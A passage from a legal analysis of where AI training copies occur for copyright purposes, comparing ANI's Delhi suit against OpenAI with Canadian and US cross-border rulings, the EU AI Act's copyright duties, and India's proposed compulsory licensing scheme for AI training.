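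A comparison group would help. ANI could test 500 reports published before training ended and 500 published afterwards, using the same kind of prompt and recording every attempt. If the model reproduced long passages from 12 of the older reports and none of the newer ones, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. This would be evidence about only those 12 reports, not ANI's whole archive. ANI might have a better chance of finding memorised reports because its subscribers publish the same wire copy on many websites, and the experts in the Getty case thought that duplicates were the main cause of memorisation.

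Stable Diffusion sometimes produced distorted versions of Getty's watermark. This showed that Getty's pictures were in the training data, but not that the model contained any particular photograph. ANI's reports begin with a place, a date and ANI's name. If ChatGPT invented a story in that format, ANI could similarly show that OpenAI had probably trained on its reports, but not that the model had memorised any of them.

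ANI would probably also need OpenAI's records. GEMA could compare ChatGPT's answers with lyrics in the training data, but ANI has not yet identified any article that OpenAI used. ANI might also need access to the model without the filters that stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, and an order requiring OpenAI to preserve old versions, since ANI can't test a deleted model. By December 2025, Stability had retired every version of Stable Diffusion at issue in Getty's case.

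Finally, ANI would need evidence of where the model is. Hosting contracts and deployment records could show whether OpenAI, or a cloud company working for it, has ever run the relevant version on a machine in India. If that version has never been run on or downloaded to a machine in India, the stored copy is abroad, even if ANI proves memorisation.

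## Canadian and United States rulings on copying that crosses a border

If ANI cannot show that a model containing its reports has ever been in India, its training claim depends again on copies in the United States. Canadian news publishers have brought a similar claim against OpenAI in Ontario, where the company also objected that the training took place elsewhere. Ontario's courts have agreed to hear the case without deciding whether Canadian copyright law covers the training. In November 2026, a federal judge in another Canadian case threw out a claim against Meta because the training took place in the United States.

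### Toronto Star v OpenAI

The publishers, who include the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, sued ten OpenAI companies in 2024. They alleged that OpenAI had infringed copyright by scraping their websites and training its models on their articles. They also accused it of breaking the websites' terms of use, getting around technical protections and unjustly enriching itself.

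OpenAI asked the Ontario Superior Court to dismiss or pause the news publishers' suit. According to Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*, the company said it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had done its crawling and training outside the province. It also asked the court to seal part of its technical evidence. Canadian Lawyer's *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc* notes a real risk of competitive harm if details of OpenAI's computing infrastructure became public. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had scraped websites hosted in Ontario or elsewhere in Canada. Both accounts could be true, because a crawler running outside Ontario can copy pages from a server inside it.

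Justice Kimmel had to decide whether the dispute had a "real and substantial connection" with Ontario. As the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) explains, the claimant must first show one of five links: the defendant lives in the province or does business there, the wrong took place there, a related contract was made there, or related property is there. The defendant can then try to show that the link is too weak. The publishers needed only a "good arguable case" at this stage, but they needed one for each company.

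On 7 November 2025 the judge found three of the links to Ontario. Some of the OpenAI companies did business in Ontario, since they sold services to customers there and ran crawlers that collected Canadian web pages. The publishers also had an arguable case that infringement took place in Ontario and that their websites' terms of use formed contracts there.

*Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), an article by the publishers' law firm, Lenczner Slaght, lists the six defendants that must defend the suit: OpenAI Inc, OpenAI Global, OAI Corporation, OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI LLC and OpenAI OpCo, which ANI is also suing in Delhi. The claims against the other four could not continue. OpenAI also argued that the United States was a more suitable place for the case, but the judge thought it fair to let "Canadian authors of Canadian-created Works" sue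 foreign companies at home.

Justice Kimmel decided only that the Ontario court had the power to hear the claims. OpenAI had argued that this power did not extend to conduct outside the territorial scope of Canada's Copyright Act, and the judge held that the Act's scope was irrelevant to the court's power. OpenAI can still raise the territorial argument later. A court must still decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright and whether the Copyright Act rules out the claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment.

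A service's effect on Canadian intellectual property or users is not one of the five links, and it would not show that Canadian law governs the copying. Some summaries make the ruling sound wider than it is. Miller Canfield's *No Office, No Problem*, for example, suggests that Canadian courts may assert jurisdiction whenever a company's services have such an effect.

The judge's list of connections with Canada included scraping Canadian sites, sending the data abroad, and using it to build products for Canadian customers. The list closely resembles Justice Bansal's chain of events in Delhi, but the Ontario judge used it only to decide which court could hear the dispute.

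OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was also about whether Ontario could hear the case. Sookman thought OpenAI had grounds to appeal because Justice Kimmel had not mentioned later Supreme Court of Canada decisions that Sookman reads as requiring a company to have a physical presence in a province to do business there. BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reports that the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 13 November 2026.

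The Canadian publishers have one claim that ANI lacks, for breach of contract. A contract can forbid automated collection of web pages wherever the collector keeps the copies, whereas copyright does not give owners a right to control access to a page. It is hard to prove, however, that a crawler's operator agreed to the terms. A British Columbia court enforced a website's terms against a commercial scraper in 2011, partly because the scraper used similar terms on its own site. In 2016 Canada's Federal Court refused to enforce a news publisher's terms because the publisher had not made its subscribers aware of them. Sookman criticises Justice Kimmel for not asking whether OpenAI knew of the publishers' terms, or whether their sites carried instructions excluding crawlers.

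### Where copying happens under Canadian law

Canadian courts also use the phrase "real and substantial connection" in a test for how far the Copyright Act itself reaches. In *SOCAN v Canadian Association of Internet Providers* (2004), a society of composers and music publishers wanted internet companies to pay royalties for music that reached Canadians, often from servers abroad. The Copyright Board, which sets royalties, had held that they could be owed only for transmissions from servers in Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. Justice Binnie reasoned that a transmission between two countries is in both of them, so Canadian law can apply whether the transmission starts or ends in Canada. Relevant factors include the locations of the content provider, the server, the intermediaries and the user.

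Justice Kimmel relied heavily on this decision to find that OpenAI had arguably infringed copyright in Ontario. Sookman objects that *SOCAN* was about communicating a work to the public. On reproduction, he cites two later federal court rulings, *Sirius Canada v CMRRA/SODRAC* (2010), on satellite radio, and *Maier Estate v Bulger* (2024), on the work of the photographer Vivian Maier. Under those decisions, a work is reproduced only where someone fixes it in a material form, so copying onto a server outside Canada does not infringe Canadian copyright, wherever the source copy is located.

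The Canadian rulings help OpenAI in Delhi because Canada's statute is similar to India's. *Copyright year in review 2025 2026* (2026) reproduces the Canadian provision, which gives the owner the sole right to reproduce a work "in any material form whatever". India's section 14 has almost the same phrase, and both statutes derive from Britain's Act of 1911. Like section 14, the Canadian provision does not expressly limit the right to copying within the country, but Canada's federal courts have read it that way. Their reading weakens ANI's argument that the lack of an express limit in section 14 allows a wider rule.

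On 24 November 2026, three days after OpenAI filed its challenge in Delhi, Justice Gagné of Canada's Federal Court struck out *Clare v Meta Platforms*, a proposed class action by four authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), the judge did so because Meta had done the copying and training in the United States. Canadian judges normally strike out a claim only if it has no reasonable prospect of success even when every alleged fact is true. A ruling on that basis would be much firmer than Justice Bansal's finding, which left the question open.

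*Clare* does not contradict the Ontario appeal decision issued 11 days earlier, because a court can have the power to hear a claim that its copyright law does not support. The publishers may try to distinguish their case by pointing to their allegation that OpenAI scraped servers in Canada. That allegation won't be enough if *Sirius* is right that the location of the source copy is irrelevant. Other Canadian courts may disagree with the Federal Court, and authors have similar suits against Meta in British Columbia and Quebec.

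These rulings do not bind Indian judges, but Indian judges do take Canadian copyright law seriously. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, says Canadian law played the key role in Justice Bansal's decision that OpenAI's training was fair dealing. OpenAI can now ask the Division Bench to also consider Canadian law on where copying takes place.

### Authorising copies abroad

American courts have considered copyright disputes that span the United States and other countries. *Subafilms v MGM-Pathé Communications* (1994) concerned *Yellow Submarine*, the Beatles' 1968 animated film. The studio distributing the film cleared it for videocassette release in the United States and overseas, although the owners said it had no right to do so. A lower court awarded the owners about $2.2 million, half of it for the foreign videos.

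The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, held that American copyright law could not support the award for the foreign videos. The American statute, like India's section 14, gives the owner the right to copy and to authorise copying. But the judges held that authorising an act infringes American copyright only if the act itself would. Copying and selling cassettes abroad would not, so it did not matter that the studio gave its permission from the United States.

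The owners also argued that foreign piracy arranged from the United States harms American copyright owners. American courts have accepted arguments about domestic harm in some other fields, including competition law, but the Ninth Circuit refused to do so for copyright. It noted that Congress had prohibited certain imports and could have written a rule for other foreign conduct. It also feared that a wider reading would upset the Berne system of separate national copyrights. OpenAI could make both points about the Indian Act, which has its own rule on imports.

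ANI's position is weaker than that of the film's owners in one respect. The studio did something in the United States that the statute expressly reserves to the owner, and even that was not enough. In Delhi, Justice Bansal identified access and transmission as the steps that took place in India, and OpenAI argues that access is not an act reserved to the owner.

### The Reuters rule: an infringing copy at home

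*Los Angeles News Service v Reuters Television International* (1998) shows how a copyright owner can recover money made abroad. During the Los Angeles riots of April 1992, the news service filmed from a helicopter as a crowd beat a truck driver, Reginald Denny. It licensed the footage to the American network NBC. Visnews, an agency partly owned by Reuters, copied NBC's broadcast in New York without a licence and sent it to subscribers in Europe and Africa.

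The lower court found that the copying in New York infringed copyright but refused to award anything for the use of the footage overseas. The Ninth Circuit reversed that refusal. It relied on *Sheldon v Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1939), in which a studio had turned a play into a film without permission. The playwrights were entitled to share in the profits from showing the film abroad because, in the judges' view, they acquired an interest in those profits as soon as the studio made the infringing negatives in the United States.

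Lawyers call this the predicate act rule. The owner must first prove a complete infringement in the United States and can then claim the profits the defendant made abroad by using the infringing copy. In a later appeal in the same case, in 2003, the Ninth Circuit limited the rule to the defendant's profits, so the news service could not recover its own lost sales overseas. The rule affects how much the defendant pays but does not make the foreign broadcasts infringements of American copyright.

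*Motorola Solutions v Hytera* (2024) concerned source code that engineers took with them when they left Motorola's office in Malaysia for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Motorola wanted Hytera's profits from radios sold around the world. The Seventh Circuit, the appeal court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, refused to allow the copyright award for foreign sales because Motorola had not proved a complete act of copying in the United States. Motorola is an Illinois company, but it also kept its code on a server in Malaysia, so the engineers may have copied it there. ANI would face the same problem if a content delivery network sent ANI's pages to OpenAI from outside India.

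Under the Reuters rule, the two steps Justice Bansal placed in India would probably not be enough, because neither is an infringing act by OpenAI. The momentary copy in a Mumbai server's memory would be a weaker basis for a claim than the tape Visnews made in New York. In *Cartoon Network v CSC Holdings* (2008), another American appeal court held that data kept in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds did not last long enough to count as a copy. Justice Bansal takes a broader view of temporary storage, but ANI would still have to show that OpenAI made the copy in Mumbai and that the copy was unlawful.

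ANI would have a better basis for a claim if a contractor in India saved 5,000 ANI reports to a disk in Mumbai for OpenAI and sent them to Virginia. ANI could then claim a complete infringement in India, subject to fair dealing. An Indian court that adopted the Reuters rule could award ANI a share of what OpenAI earned abroad from those copies, without holding that the Act covers training in Virginia. That share would be as hard to calculate as in an American suit.

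### Polish television on American screens

In *Spanski Enterprises v Telewizja Polska* (2018), the copying took place abroad but the audience was in the United States. Spanski, a Canadian company, held the exclusive rights to show certain Polish programmes in North and South America. Telewizja Polska, Poland's public broadcaster, was supposed to block viewers there from watching them on its website. It left 51 episodes open to American viewers, and the trial judge found that its employees had done this deliberately. The court awarded Spanski $60,000 an episode, a total of just over $3 million.

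The broadcaster argued that it had done everything in Poland, where it uploaded the episodes and kept its servers. The federal appeal court in Washington rejected this defence. The American statute gives owners control over public performances, and the episodes had played on screens in the United States, so the judges did not need to extend the statute to Poland. They also thought that copyright in works available online would be almost worthless if it did not protect against streams from abroad.

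That concern resembles Justice Bansal's fear that companies would escape Indian law by moving their servers. The Washington court, however, had already found that the performances, which are protected acts, took place in the United States. It held the broadcaster liable for those performances and did not treat the files stored in Poland as infringements of US copyright.

*Spanski* therefore supports ANI's output claim. If ChatGPT gives a user in Delhi a substantial part of an ANI report, an Indian court can treat the answer as an infringement in India even if every computer that produced it is in Virginia. The training claim differs because it concerns text copied from India onto a disk abroad that nobody in India can read.

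The table compares these rulings with Justice Bansal's treatment of the training claim. "At home" means in the country whose copyright law the owner relied on.

| Case | What happened at home | What happened abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Subafilms* | The studio authorised video releases | Others copied and sold the videos | No liability for the foreign videos |
| *Los Angeles News Service* | Visnews copied the footage | Subscribers received and used it | The owner could claim foreign profits |
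| *Spanski* | Viewers watched 51 episodes | The broadcaster stored and streamed them | Liability for the performances at home |
| *ANI v OpenAI* (training) | Access and transmission | Storage and training | Act not shown to be inapplicable |

### The case for treating a transfer as one act

ANI can find some support in American case law for treating a cross-border transfer as a single act. In *National Football League v PrimeTime 24* (2000), a satellite company picked up American football broadcasts in the United States and relayed them to subscribers in Canada. The company argued that any public performance happened in Canada, where people watched. The Second Circuit, the appeal court for New York, held that a performance includes every step by which a work reaches its audience. The company had taken the first step in the United States by sending the signal to a satellite, so American law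 applied.

The Ninth Circuit had come close to the opposite view in *Allarcom v General Instrument* (1995), which also involved satellite signals sent from the United States to Canada. It thought that any infringement was complete only when viewers in Canada received the signal. Under that approach, a company could send unlicensed programmes out of a country without breaching that country's copyright law. The New York court's approach and Justice Binnie's in *SOCAN* both avoid this odd result.

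A practical argument also supports applying the same approach to reproduction. When ANI's website sends a report to 1,000 readers in Virginia, the transmission is connected with both countries under the Canadian test for communication. If the website sends the same packets to a crawler that saves them, only the location of the disk in Virginia matters under the *Sirius* rule, even though the machines in India do the same work. A publisher could reasonably ask why India has an interest in the first transfer but none in the second, which may do more damage to its business.

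Justice Binnie also accepted that two countries might regulate one transfer, with royalties due in both the sending and the receiving country. He thought governments should solve that problem by treaty, and that courts did not have to treat either country as unconnected to the transmission. ANI could make the same argument about the overlap between Indian and American law.

These arguments make the chain-of-events reasoning more plausible than *Subafilms* alone would suggest, but it still requires an infringing act by OpenAI. In *PrimeTime 24*, the satellite company operated the equipment that sent the signal from the United States, and sending it was part of a public performance, which the statute reserves to the copyright owner. By contrast, ANI or its host operates the web server that sends an ANI report, and sending a report to one crawler for private storage is not obviously a communication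 to the public.

*Spanski* makes it harder to hold OpenAI responsible for sending the text. The Polish broadcaster pointed out that its system responded automatically when viewers chose an episode, but the judges held that the broadcaster, not the viewer, had performed the work. By that logic, a web server's operator is responsible for what the server sends, even when someone else's crawler requested it. ANI would have to argue that a crawler differs from a viewer because its operator wants to keep the text.

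Treating a transfer as a single act also leaves open which country it takes place in. *NTP v Research in Motion* (2005), an American patent case over BlackBerry's email service, gave one possible answer. The service sent messages between American users through a relay in Canada. The court held that they used the system as a whole in the United States because they controlled it and benefited from it there. Applied to training, that test would place the whole operation in the United States, where OpenAI controls the crawler and uses the text.

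The Division Bench could instead adopt Justice Binnie's factors and extend them to reproduction, which the Canadian federal courts have refused to do. ANI's newsroom and ChatGPT's Indian users would favour applying Indian law, while OpenAI's crawler and storage would count against it. The location of ANI's web server, which Justice Bansal did not establish, could decide the outcome. Developers would at least know which connections matter, but the judges would have to find a basis for the test in section 14.

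## The EU AI Act and India's licensing proposal: duties tied to the market

A legislature can avoid deciding where copying took place by regulating the sale of a model instead of the copying used to train it. The European Union partly did this in its AI Act of 2024, and a committee advising the Indian government proposed a licensing scheme that could work similarly. Such a rule applies when a developer offers its model to people in the country, so the locations of the crawler, the web server and the training disk, which ANI and OpenAI dispute, would matter much less.

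### The copyright policy in the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 2, the Act covers these providers wherever they are based, if they place a model on the EU market. They can do that by offering the model for download or by letting customers use it over the internet. The Act therefore covers remote services like the one that fell outside Britain's import rule in the Getty case.

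Article 53(1)(c) requires these providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including how they find and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, which for online material they can do with a machine-readable notice, such as a robots.txt file that excludes certain crawlers. A company that copies a reserved work in Europe cannot rely on the exception and normally needs a licence.

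Article 53(1)(d) also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the Act's statement about training abroad explicitly mentions only the copyright policy.

Suppose a newspaper in Milan excludes AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, and a developer in Virginia copies its articles for training anyway. On the territorial view, the copying does not infringe Italian copyright. But if the developer then sells the model in Italy, it may breach Article 53(1)(c) by ignoring the opt-out. Article 4(3) does not limit opt-outs to European owners, so ANI could use one too.

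### A recital about training abroad

The statement that the place of training does not matter comes from a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for an EU law. The European Commission's *Recital 106* states that providers should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. This is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

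In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that recitals are not binding and cannot justify departing from a law's articles, though judges use them to interpret unclear wording. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law but does not mention training abroad. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) explains that copyright law regulates training according to where it happens. A developer could therefore argue that its copying in Virginia complies with EU copyright law because that law does not cover it. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality can a fix* (2025) reports Quintais's view that the recital causes more confusion than clarity.

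The European Commission can reply that Article 53(1)(c) specifically requires providers to find and respect opt-outs, which a developer can do anywhere. The requirement would achieve little if it applied only to training in Europe, since developers train many of the largest models elsewhere. On this reading, which seems the better one, Recital 106 clarifies the article without contradicting it. The EU legislature could have avoided the argument by putting the words about training abroad in the article.

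### A regulatory duty without a claim for damages

Breaching Article 53 is separate from infringing copyright. The AI Act gives the Milan newspaper no right to damages for each copied article, and any fine goes to public funds. Under *Recital 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, should check that they have met their duties without assessing the training data work by work, and the enforcement of copyright law is unaffected. A provider with an excellent copyright policy could therefore still infringe German copyright by storing memorised song lyrics on a server in Frankfurt.

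A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt instructions, not to bypass paywalls, and to give copyright owners a contact point for complaints. OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

The duties in Article 53 took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model from the market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines do not require providers to retrain those models if retraining would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used its powers over a copyright policy.

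In a non-binding resolution in March 2026, the European Parliament called for EU copyright law to apply to all generative AI models on the EU market, wherever their developers trained them. That could let a copyright owner sue in Europe over copying in Virginia, a right that Article 53 of the AI Act does not give. Only the Commission can formally propose such a law.

### Exporting EU law or setting a condition of sale

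Critics say that the AI Act exports EU copyright law. Commenting on a draft of Recital 106, an article on JD Supra said that it "clearly seeks to apply EU copyright worldwide". Sookman (2024) described a similar view, that the Act's copyright duty would extend the territorial reach of EU copyright law to training it would not ordinarily cover. A developer in California, for example, might have to leave out text that American law allows it to use.

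The usual reply is that the EU is only setting a condition for entering its market. The law firm Freshfields thought the copyright provisions were apparently meant to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which developers would train wherever copyright was weakest. The EU already has similar product rules, such as its ban on selling cosmetics that were tested on animals to meet EU cosmetics rules, even if the tests took place abroad. A company can still lawfully run such a test in Ohio, but it cannot then sell the product in the EU.

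The reply works better in law than in practice. Training a large model is so expensive that most developers will want to sell the same one everywhere. An opt-out in Milan could therefore keep an article out of the training data for a model used in Chicago. But developers can train a separate model for Europe or stay out of that market, and the Act does not make their copying in America unlawful. The critics' objection is stronger against the European Parliament's proposal, which would extend copyright law itself.

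### India's compulsory licence

In April 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), whose responsibilities include copyright, set up a committee on generative AI. Its members included Adarsh Ramanujan, one of the Delhi High Court's two advisers in ANI's case. The committee set out its plan in DPIIT's working paper *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025).

Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted a broad exception for text and data mining, while publishers, broadcasters and record companies wanted to negotiate voluntary licences. The committee's majority rejected both ideas. It also rejected the EU's opt-out because small creators might not know how to use it and could not check whether developers respected it. The members from Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, dissented and supported an exception with an opt-out.

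The majority recommended a compulsory blanket licence. Developers could train on any copyright work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse, but developers could not use the licence to bypass paywalls or technical protections. Developers would pay royalties to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. It would divide the money among organisations representing different classes of work, which would then pay owners who had registered their works. The digital policy group Open Future, in *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), called the plan "probably the most comprehensive attempt by a government" to set up such payments.

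A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of the developer's gross global revenue from the AI system, excluding taxes. It would review the rate every three years, and companies or owners could challenge it in court. Developers would pay nothing during training but would pay every year once the system earned money, even if they had trained it before the law changed. If a developer sold its system, the buyer would take over the payments.

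The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wanted to exempt developers with revenue below a minimum. The majority thought this unnecessary because a small company would owe only a small royalty. Developers that trained partly on their own material would pay proportionately less.

### Developers that train abroad

The DPIIT committee did not directly explain how the licence would apply to a developer that trains abroad. But it decided not to bar courts from granting injunctions, partly because owners might struggle to make an unwilling developer pay, especially if both the developer and the training were outside India. This reasoning suggests that the committee expected foreign developers to owe royalties.

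The committee also argued on economic grounds that developers earning money in India should share some of it with Indian creators whose works they had used. It quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called India the company's second-largest market.

But a copyright licence only permits what would otherwise infringe. If the Copyright Act does not cover copying in Virginia, an American developer needs no Indian licence to copy there and could refuse to pay. The scheme would then have the same territorial problem as ANI's training claim. India's Parliament could solve this by requiring developers to pay the royalty whenever they earn money from a model in India, whether or not the training infringed Indian copyright.

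The committee came close to such a rule by making royalties payable only after "commercialisation", but it did not say that this must happen in India. Read literally, its proposal could cover a Brazilian company with no Indian customers that trained its model on a few Indian film reviews.

### A worked example

The committee did not propose a royalty rate. The table shows what two imaginary developers would owe if the government set the rate at 1%, first on worldwide revenue, as the committee recommended, and then on Indian revenue alone.

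| | Worldwide revenue | Indian revenue | 1% of worldwide revenue | 1% of Indian revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer training in Virginia | $2 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| Developer training in Bengaluru | $10 million | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The American company would pay 20% of its Indian revenue under the committee's formula, while the Indian company would pay 1%. If 25% of the American company's training data was its own, a proportional reduction would lower its royalty to $15 million.

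Suppose its disclosure form showed that literary works, which include news articles, made up 60% of the remaining data. The organisation for literary works would receive $9 million. If it had no administrative costs and paid the same amount for each of 3 million registered works, each work would earn $3. ANI would receive $600,000 a year if it had registered 200,000 articles. Other companies would also pay, so ANI's total could be higher, but the organisation could choose to pay more for works it considered valuable.

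Basing the royalty on worldwide revenue makes some sense, because an Indian article used in training may improve answers in Chicago as much as in Delhi. But if 20 countries each charged 1% on the same basis, the American developer would owe 20% of its worldwide revenue. A royalty on local revenue would avoid this and tie the charge more clearly to each country's market.

### The proposal after the July ruling

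The DPIIT committee wanted Parliament to act because it thought lawsuits would take too long to settle the law. In February 2024, DPIIT's parent ministry, the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, had still considered existing law adequate, according to SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026). The article also criticised the committee for proposing new rights without analysing the accompanying duties and liabilities.

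Progress has been slow since then, and the compulsory licence remains a proposal. CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy* reports that the government extended the deadline for comments to 6 February 2026. The committee also planned a second paper, on copyright in AI-generated works and liability for infringing answers. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the paper was due in February and still not ready.

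The committee left open whether fair dealing already covers training. In July, Justice Bansal provisionally found that it covered OpenAI's training, which would let the company train without paying. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, contrasted the ruling with the committee's plan to make developers pay, but noted that licences could still sometimes be necessary under the ruling. Justice Bansal and the committee both worried about the cost of negotiating with many owners, but this concern is a weaker argument against the committee's plan because a single licence would replace those negotiations.

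If higher courts confirm the fair-dealing finding, Parliament would have to exclude AI training from that exception or make the royalty payable even where the exception applies. Otherwise, developers would have little reason to accept the licence. Under the scheme, ANI would have a right to payment but could no longer refuse to let developers train on its work. It told the committee that it wanted voluntary licences like those OpenAI has signed with foreign news organisations.

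### Collecting from a company with no local servers

Suppose a company in Toronto sells subscriptions to a chatbot in Europe and India but has no offices, staff or servers in either place. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, it must normally appoint a representative in the EU before offering its model there. The Commission can contact that representative, demand documents and impose a fine. If the company ignores the fine, collecting it in Canada will be difficult because courts in common-law countries generally do not enforce foreign penalties. The Commission's stronger threat is to order the model off the European market, though it would be hard to stop people downloading a model hosted elsewhere.

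The Indian committee did not propose a local representative or a regulator with power to impose fines. It relied more on lawsuits. Once an owner had shown a prima facie case, a developer that denied using other people's works would have to prove that it had not used them. This rule would have helped ANI, which could not identify any article OpenAI had used in training.

An Indian court could order the Toronto company to pay, but a Canadian court might refuse to enforce the judgment if it regarded the royalty as a tax. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), Britain's highest court refused to help India collect tax from a company in England. Scaria (2026), the other adviser in ANI's case, has already raised the tax comparison in the title of a paper on the Indian proposal, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* A royalty that goes to copyright owners looks less like a tax than one that goes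 to the government, but the compulsory rate and the welfare fund for some unclaimed money could support the comparison.

India has collected money from companies without a local presence before. Between 2016 and 2025, it charged a levy on online advertising sold by foreign companies, and the Indian businesses that bought the ads deducted the levy from their payments. Parliament could use the same method for businesses that buy AI services, though it would be less practical for individual subscribers.

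The two approaches also differ for developers that give their models away. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies even to free, openly licensed models, whereas India's proposed royalty is a percentage of revenue, so a developer with no revenue would owe nothing.

### Berne and TRIPS

The AI Act fits the Berne Convention's system of separate national copyrights fairly well, because Article 53 leaves the question of whether copying in Virginia infringes to American law. The opt-out is more open to challenge. Berne forbids countries to make protection depend on formalities, so an owner could object that they lose control over data mining if they don't add a notice to a website. The EU can reply that the work remains protected against other uses and that the notice only limits an exception.

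This problem is harder under India's plan. Owners could not refuse the licence, so their only right over lawful training would be payment, and they would have to register to receive it. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American trade group that commented on the proposal, represents more than 2 million creators. Many American authors may never hear of the Indian register, but the licence would still cover their books. Parliament would also have to let foreign owners share the royalties on equal terms, despite the committee's emphasis on Indian creators, because Berne and TRIPS require national treatment.

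A compulsory licence must also meet the treaties' limits on copying without permission, which allow exceptions only in certain special cases. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the United States had breached TRIPS by letting most bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The panel thought an exception had to be narrow. India's licence would serve a single purpose, but it is hard to describe as narrow because it would cover every lawfully accessed work and every commercial developer. India could point out that its licence, unlike the American exemption, would pay owners. This would reduce the harm to them but would not make the licence narrower.
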